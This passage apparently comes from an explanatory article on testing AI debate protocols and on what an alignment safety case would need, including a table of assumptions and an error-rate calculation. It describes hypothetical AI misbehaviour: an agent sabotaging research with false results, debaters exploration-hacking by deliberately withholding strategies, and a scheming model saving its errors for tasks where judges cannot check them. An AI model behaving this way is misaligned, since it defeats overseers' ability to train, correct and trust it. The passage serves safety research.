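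A small test can also miss a protocol's real benefit. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit on code, they could reliably detect only gains above 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1. They treat these results as evidence against a large gain, but not as proof that there was no gain.

### What a safety case would need

To claim that a system is safe, a developer has to show much more than good test results. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out the conditions for such a claim. It considers an AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. Each run might last 12 hours and produce something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger the paper examines is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

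| What must hold | What the tests can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play | Whether either side is still improving | Whether a debater is deliberately avoiding a better strategy |
| With such play, the system is rarely wrong | Error rates on questions with known answers | Error rates on questions nobody can check |
| The error rate stays low during use, while training continues | Drift on the test questions | Drift on tasks unlike the test questions |
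| A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Almost nothing | What an attacker could do with those errors |

A debater might avoid a strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One possible check is to keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that exploration hacking hasn't occurred. The researchers don't know a reliable way to rule it out, and they call this a major gap.

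To meet the second condition, the developer must show that obfuscated arguments don't stop debate from matching the result of examining every branch, that examining every branch would find the truth, and that small errors in the inputs wouldn't change the answer. The planted-flaw test bears on the first requirement. The last requirement is the stability assumption, and the researchers left the space for its evidence blank.

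The judges' mistakes also must not be too systematic, because only random mistakes average out over training. The researchers suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the developer can compare human verdicts with known answers.

If safety depends on an error rate below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 cases without an error to support that claim with 95% confidence, because a system with a 0.1% error rate would get through all 3,000 without an error only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the real tasks resemble the test, but a scheming model could save its errors for tasks where the judge can't catch them. The researchers therefore assume that every remaining error does the worst possible damage, and they rely on the datacentre's isolation and regular resets to limit what a few errors can achieve. They don't believe that current techniques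 can support a strong safety argument of this kind.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases in general for tending to justify a system after its developers have built it. Safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By that standard, a builder would plan these tests while still choosing the protocol, and a failed test could change the design.

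### When nobody knows the answer

All these tests need known answers, but debate is most useful where the answers aren't known. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether their results for code, logic and mathematics will carry over to less clear-cut tasks. The Google DeepMind researchers expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. In such fields, a developer can check whether human verdicts look reasonable and are free of known biases, but this won't reveal biases that nobody has noticed.

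The answers assumed to be correct can also be wrong. If a critic finds a real error in an answer labelled as right, the test counts the critic as mistaken. Elasky and colleagues found that machine-generated labels were often wrong, and abandoned several datasets partly for this reason. Their debates also exposed programming tasks whose descriptions didn't match the tests used to grade them. A tester should therefore review cases where the judge disagrees with the label before blaming the judge.

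A test would be closer to real use if it used questions about experiments whose results aren't in yet. Nobody could have memorised the answers, and the tester could score the verdicts once the results are in. This works for predictions, but a research plan or a value judgement may never have a result to compare with the verdict.
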